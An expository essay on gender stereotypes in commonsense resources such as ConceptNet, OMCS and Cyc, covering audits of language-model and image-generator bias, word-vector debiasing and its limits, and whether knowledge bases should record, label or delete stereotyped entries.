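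The listener can matter as well as the characters. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, those for sons differed modestly from those for daughters. Words about agency were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and words about communion were 6.7% less frequent. When people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgments of warmth matched the word counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgments of agency hardly did (0.25). Parents are therefore more likely to notice the difference in warmth than the difference in agency.

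### How the findings fit together

The apparent conflict between findings that models favor men and findings that they favor women is much smaller when the results are compared in the same language. Kazemi and colleagues found their largest shifts in Hindi and Yoruba, while their English scripts were about half male. Chen and colleagues worked in English and studied only occupations, whereas nearly half of Kazemi and colleagues' roles were domestic activities. The remaining difference could come from the models, the roles or the way each team identified gender, and no study has varied these one at a time.

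Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, gave ten bias tests to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The results depended heavily on the form of the test. The models tended to choose women when picking between equally good job candidates, but they tended to follow traditional stereotypes when describing people freely or working out whom a pronoun referred to. The tests' rankings of the most biased models agreed no better than chance.

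Two well-known tests that ask about stereotypes directly found almost none, because most of the models answered "unknown" or "equal". That is the correct response when, for example, a story mentions a man and a woman and doesn't reveal which one is the nurse. The models in the four-country study readily said that women do most of the grocery shopping, but they were asked who usually does a task in a given country, such as the shopping in Kenya. "Unknown" would be unhelpful there, and Kazemi and colleagues had told the models not to avoid the question.

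Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests with only 12 to 40 questions each, so their exact scores may differ from those the original tests would give.

### Dolls, sports and the newest models

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) uses phrases that are closer to the actions in OMCS. The researchers tested ten models, most from 2026, on sentences that a child might write about toys, hobbies, sports and personality. In one sentence the child's favorite toy is a doll, and in another it is a Superman figure. Each model received each sentence ten times and had to imagine the writer, giving a name, age and gender.

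The table shows how often a model went against the stereotype, with a nonbinary writer counting as half.

| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% |

All of these models mostly followed the stereotype, but they departed from it in different ways. Qwen3.6 treated the child as a boy in every masculine sentence, but it followed the stereotype less consistently in feminine ones. Mistral Small 4 showed the reverse pattern. The figures slightly understate how often the models went against stereotypes, because three of the 20 sentences of each kind stated the child's gender.

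As with guessing who does the laundry, the stereotyped answer may be the best guess for a single doll owner. But if someone asks for ten imaginary doll owners and gets ten girls, the list leaves out the boys who also like dolls.

### Pictures of everyday activities

Image generators show a similar pattern. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gave five open models prompts based on 1,405 everyday activities described by American crowd workers, using neutral phrases such as "a person" or "a friend". The share of women among the people shown doing laundry was close to that in the American time-use survey (about 68% in the images and 75% in the survey), but it was much lower than in the survey for maintaining cars (8% and 25%) and playing computer games (9% and 41%). *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models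 via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) found that "a person playing music" was usually shown as a man. These are all older models, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which compares successive generations, covers occupations instead of household tasks.

### What this means for knowledge bases

None of these studies tested a commonsense knowledge base. Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, so a model's script about a male cook is not evidence that ConceptNet associates cooking with men.

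The results are more relevant to resources that language models write. A team could ask a model who usually does the shopping and store the answer, or have the model write thousands of everyday scenes and extract facts from them. If the model behaved like those in the four-country study, the answers would mostly name women, while the scenes would show about as many men as women. Scenes in Hindi would probably show more men than scenes in English. Two knowledge bases from the same model could then differ on gender because their makers collected the facts differently.

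A neutral knowledge base also doesn't guarantee neutral output. Suppose a program retrieves the fact that cooking requires ingredients and passes it to a language model, which writes a story about a man in a kitchen. The fact doesn't mention gender, so removing or rewording it wouldn't necessarily change who does the cooking.

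## Should a commonsense resource record gender stereotypes, label them or remove them?

Even if neutral facts don't guarantee neutral output, the maintainers of a knowledge base still have to decide what to do with an entry such as "women knit". They can record it like any other fact, label it as something that certain people expect, or delete it.

### The case for recording them

Herdağdelen and Baroni wanted to record stereotypes so that systems could understand people, although they didn't want an AI system to have prejudices of its own.

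Suppose a teenager called Tom tells his family that he has taken up knitting, and they are surprised. To explain their reaction, a program needs the information that many people associate knitting with women. Without it, the program might attribute their surprise to Tom having no time for a hobby.

The wording of a stored stereotype affects the answers a program gives. A program that has stored "many people associate knitting with women" can answer that the family may think of knitting as a women's hobby. If it has stored "women knit" instead, it has no record of whose view this is and may answer that knitting is for women. Herdağdelen and Baroni's plan to tag the actions in OMCS as masculine, feminine or neutral has the same weakness. Tagging "knit" as "feminine" would make the stereotype easy to find, but would also make it look like a property of knitting.

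Such records are also less necessary than they were in 2011. Kazemi and colleagues found that language models already describe local expectations fairly well when asked, so the main advantage of a stored record now is that people can check where it came from.

### Using the same score to choose Tom's hobbies

Herdağdelen and Baroni list personalized search and recommendations among the possible uses of data from their methods. They don't describe such a system, but a simple one for hobby classes might rank the classes for a male user like this:

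score = interest + 0.2 × rating

Here "interest" is the site's estimate from his searches, and "rating" is the rating score, from -2 (feminine) to 2 (masculine). With invented numbers for Tom, the result is

| Class | Interest | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting | 0.8 | -1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cycling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Tom is more interested in knitting, but the site shows him cycling first. Better ratings wouldn't fix this, because they would still measure what other people expect, not what Tom likes. If he signs up for cycling because it's at the top of the page, the site will record one more man choosing cycling over knitting, which will seem to confirm the rating.

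Relying on averages is easier to justify when a new user hasn't searched for anything. But masculinity ratings are a poor substitute for data on enjoyment. Ruben and colleagues found that straight cisgender men enjoyed "feminine" activities about as much as "masculine" ones. The site could also ask new users what they like.

The expectation about knitting helps a program understand Tom's family, but a program that uses that expectation to choose for Tom is acting on the stereotype.

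### Criticism of Cyc

Critics raised this danger about Cyc before OMCS had collected much data. Cyc was a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Its founder, Lenat (1995), recalls starting it with Mary Shepherd in 1984 with "little chance of success". One aim was to keep specialized programs from making absurd mistakes, such as when a skin disease program diagnosed a rusty car with measles.

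Sherron (2000), in *Constructing Common Sense*, warned that Cyc might contain stereotypes about women and draw conclusions from them that users would not see. For example, if Cyc stored "nurses are women" and was told that Sam is a nurse, it could infer that Sam is a woman and use that in further reasoning, while the user would see only the final answer. Lenat hoped for billions of copies of Cyc, and Sherron feared that software this widespread would end up "solidifying the original stereotype among users of the program".

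Sherron also objected to the idea that there is one common sense. Lenat had described it as knowledge shared by everyone, including professors, waitresses, six-year-old children and lawyers. Alison Adam replied in *Artificial Knowing* (1998), a feminist study of AI, that these people could easily disagree about what everyone knows. She called Cyc's models of the world "hegemonic" because they unconsciously reflected the views of people in privileged positions. Semantic Web Company's *Common vs. Marginalized Knowledge* (2008) returned to her criticism when the UMBEL project was taking concepts from OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc. Any bias in those concepts could spread to resources whose makers had never worked on Cyc.

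Sherron gives no example of a gender stereotype that Cyc contained. The argument relies partly on an analogy with *National Geographic*, which a study had accused of perpetuating racism while claiming to be unbiased. The argument is better read as a warning that Cyc could contain gender stereotypes than as evidence that it did.

Herdağdelen and Baroni quote this warning in support of making stereotypes explicit. Doing so would address the part about hidden assumptions, since people can't challenge a stereotype they can't find. But a program could still draw conclusions from a stereotype after someone had found it, as the hobby site would by using an explicit score.

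### Deleting entries

Deletion makes the most sense for insults. A system that deals with people gains little from a triple that links "lady" to an obscenity.

Even obvious cases are hard to keep out. In 2017, ConceptNet's maintainers filtered out harmful statements by "disruptive or confused" OMCS contributors. They had removed some of these before, but a change in the format of the terms broke the filters. The triple about "lady" was still there when Mehrabi and colleagues audited a later version.

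Automatic filters can also miss stereotypes. The filter Mehrabi and colleagues tried would not have removed "women cook", and it made COMeT's output valid less often.

Filtering by the crowd ratings could catch stereotypes of that kind, but it would delete too much. "Feel cold" has a rating score of -1.20 and "get assistance" -1.33, so removing every action more than one point from neutral would delete both, along with useful facts such as why people put on a coat. It also wouldn't remove the association, which came from the raters rather than from the entry for "feel cold".

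### Adjusting the word vectors

ConceptNet's maintainers also publish word vectors called Numberbatch, which combine the knowledge in ConceptNet with vectors that other groups computed from text. In April 2017 they began adjusting these vectors to reduce stereotypes, as they explain in *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04*. The adjustment changes only the vectors, not the triples in ConceptNet.

The method comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* It starts with a gender direction, like the one researchers use to compute gender scores from word vectors. The next step is to decide which words should differ by gender. "Mother" and "father" should, but "homemaker" and "programmer" shouldn't. ConceptNet's maintainers relied on judgments that Bolukbasi's team had collected from crowd workers, and trained a classifier to extend them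 to other words. For each word that shouldn't differ by gender, they then removed the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction (with length 1), and w · g measures how far the word leans toward one gender. The new vector, w′, doesn't lean either way.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect in this invented example. The first number is the position along the gender direction, with negative values for women.

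| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (-0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (-0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (0.5, -0.6) | (0, -0.6) |
| mechanic | (0.6, -0.7) | (0, -0.7) |

ConceptNet's maintainers reduced gender bias to almost nothing by their own measure. Doing so lowered accuracy on tests of word meaning by about 1%. They checked the result on words other than those they had used to find the bias.

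ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* went further, stating that "there is no trade-off" between accuracy and less prejudice. With Numberbatch, a program that classified words as positive or negative was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for GloVe, another popular set of vectors. It also treated names from different ethnic groups more equally. But Numberbatch differs from GloVe in other ways, including its use of ConceptNet, so the extra accuracy may have nothing to do with the adjustment. The 1% loss is the better estimate of how much the adjustment itself reduces performance.

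### What the adjustment leaves behind

In the small example, the second number still separates nurses and receptionists from engineers and mechanics. A program given the gender that people associate with two of these jobs could easily predict it for the other two.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens with real vectors. They took the 500 words that leaned most toward women and the 500 that leaned most toward men before Bolukbasi's adjustment. Then they had a program sort the adjusted vectors into two groups by similarity, without telling it anything about gender. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment and about 50% for random groups.

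They also trained a classifier on 1,000 adjusted words, and it correctly predicted the original gender leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others. The researchers concluded that the method mostly hides gender bias. A program that screens job applications, for instance, could still learn to favor one group of words over the other without seeing "he" or "she".

Some of what remains isn't a stereotype. The words that leaned most toward women included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which the project's lists of inherently gendered words had evidently missed. We would expect these words to be similar to one another. Nurses and caregivers also do similar work, so their vectors should be close whatever people think about gender. The test can't separate this similarity from stereotypes.

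Gonen and Goldberg didn't test Numberbatch, but the same pattern appears in some vectors other than theirs. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) applied the same adjustment to four sets of Dutch vectors. In three of them, the program sorted the words almost perfectly before and after the adjustment.

Later methods have had mixed results. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reported that a modified adjustment left less of this grouping than earlier methods. *[RE] Double-Hard Debias* (2021) tried to repeat the work but lacked the information to reproduce a closely related test, and got drastically different results after filling the gaps with its own assumptions. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) changed the text used to compute ordinary word vectors, but also failed to separate professions from gender. Masking typical men's and women's names worked slightly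 better than removing gendered words, so names may be an important source of the bias. The paper reports more success with contextual vectors, a newer type that depends on the sentence around the word.

In the most direct comparison that includes Numberbatch, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez's *WEFE*, seven sets of word vectors were ranked on four measures of gender bias. Numberbatch was the least biased on one measure and second least on the other three. On one measure, where 0 means no bias, it scored 0.37, while the ordinary word2vec vectors scored 0.90 and the version that Bolukbasi's team had adjusted scored 0.16. Numberbatch also ranked first on general quality, while the adjustment seemed to move word2vec from third place to fifth.

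These are good results for Numberbatch, but all four measures test how words for women and men relate to other words, which is close to what the adjustment was designed to change. They don't show whether words like "nurse" and "receptionist" still group together. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, also found much less bias in ConceptNet's vectors than in two alternatives, but they tested for bias by nationality and religion, not gender.

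ConceptNet's maintainers conceded in 2019 that this kind of adjustment is insufficient, but they didn't see that as a reason to stop. Continuing seems reasonable, as long as users don't assume the adjusted vectors are free of stereotypes.

### Does removing bias damage meaning?

Some critics object to the goal of removing bias. Schmidt quotes the claim, from a 2016 draft on bias in word vectors and a related blog post, that bias is part of meaning and that removing it "necessarily harms meaning". On a personal blog, Harrowell made a similar objection to ConceptNet's clean-up. On this view, a project meant to help computers understand English has to describe the language as people use it, including their prejudices.

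The computer scientist Hal Daumé III, commenting on Princeton CITP's post *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, doubted that gender is part of what "doctor" or "nurse" means. The words are correlated with gender, but someone who learns that a nurse is a man hasn't misunderstood the word.

Daumé's distinction is sound, but a program may need the correlation as well as the definition. It can't use the definition of knitting to explain why Tom's family is surprised. Word vectors are a bad place to keep the correlation because they can only place "knitting" closer to women or further away. A knowledge base could record that the association is merely what some people think, which a vector can't do.

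### What a label would need

Sherron proposed that Cyc could hold many "microtheories" instead of one common sense. A microtheory is a set of statements that holds in a particular context, such as a culture, a period or a point of view. Each would be tagged with its developer, so that users could trace a conclusion to the people behind it. Two microtheories could contradict each other without causing problems. Cyc already supported this structure, although Sherron noted that it didn't yet include multiple perspectives.

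For a gender stereotype, the stored statement would change from "X" to "people in this place and year expect X". The next table shows how much of this label the 2011 study could supply for "become nurse".

| Part of the label | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| Source | Herdağdelen and Baroni's crowd ratings |
| Whose expectation | A few of 112 online workers, with no record of their gender or country |
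| Date | Probably between February 2010 and February 2011 |
| Question | How feminine or masculine the phrase is |
| Average | -2.00 |
| Spread | None, because everyone whose answer counted gave the same one |
| Type of expectation | Unclear (personal opinion, or a belief about what others think) |

An accurate label would therefore record that a few people from unknown places considered becoming a nurse typically feminine around 2010. That is a much weaker claim than "nurses are women". For most other actions, the printed averages don't show how much the ratings varied, so the label would lack that information as well.

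Gender stereotypes can change completely from one country to another. Americans and Indians disagreed about "secretary" in the four-country survey, so a label that didn't name a country would be wrong for one of the two groups.

The date of a rating matters because expectations change. Bryson (2017), in *faq for our semantics paper*, argues that word vectors will improve along with society if people keep updating them. This is optimistic, since new vectors are also trained on old text. Luminoso, the company behind Numberbatch, warns that systems trained on existing text tend to repeat past inequalities. If ratings carried dates, a user could at least leave out the old ones.

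Good labels would also be expensive. Collecting 20 ratings for each of the 49,754 actions in OMCS would take nearly a million answers, which would cover only one country at one time. Starting with the actions that a particular system needs would be more practical.

### Would software respect the label?

Software that looks up individual records can handle labeled records differently if its developers write a rule for it. They could let the program that explains the family's surprise use records of expectations, and keep those records from the program that recommends hobbies.

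A label is less likely to affect software that learns from the whole resource. COMeT learns from the two concepts and the relation in each triple, so its training would not include a date or a list of raters stored elsewhere. Putting the label inside the sentence might not help much either, because a model trained on "some Americans in 2010 expected nurses to be women" could still learn only to connect nurses with women. Developers also can't rely on an instruction to ignore stereotypes, since the instructions that Kazemi and colleagues added to their prompts didn't work reliably.

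Keeping gender expectations in a separate file is safer. Herdağdelen and Baroni published their ratings as a separate dataset, so nobody who trains a model on OMCS alone will include them by accident.

A developer who does combine the two could test the system by deleting the expectations and running it again. Its explanations of the family's surprise should get worse, but its recommendations for Tom should stay the same. If knitting moves up his list, the site was using the stereotype to decide what to recommend to him.

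Passing this test doesn't prove the site is fair, because the site could learn the same association from other users' behavior. Hiding Tom's gender wouldn't prevent that if his other searches gave it away. ConceptNet's maintainers describe an alternative from Google: leave the data alone and correct the final decision. For the hobby site, this could mean checking that men and women who search for knitting equally often are shown it equally often. The maintainers worry that doing this for every product would take endless work, but they recommend both approaches to anyone who controls a whole system.

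### Who chooses the target?

Every option requires someone to decide what the result should look like. Cyc's staff chose what counted as common sense, and crowd workers helped decide which words in Numberbatch should have no gender. Luminoso calls the term "de-biasing" somewhat overpromising because no algorithm can test for objective fairness, so designers can only choose goals and build toward them.

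How a resource should treat gender in its entry for "nurse" depends on the task. A company that makes hospital uniforms in Sweden needs to know that about 90% of nurses there are women. A website that suggests careers to teenagers should not use that figure when a boy asks about nursing. A program that explains why the boy's friends teased him needs data on what they expect, which may be neither gender-neutral nor in line with the actual figure.

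The maintainers of a general resource can't choose correctly for all of these users, because they don't know who they will be. ConceptNet's maintainers acknowledged this in 2019 and told people who use Numberbatch to test their own systems for harmful effects.
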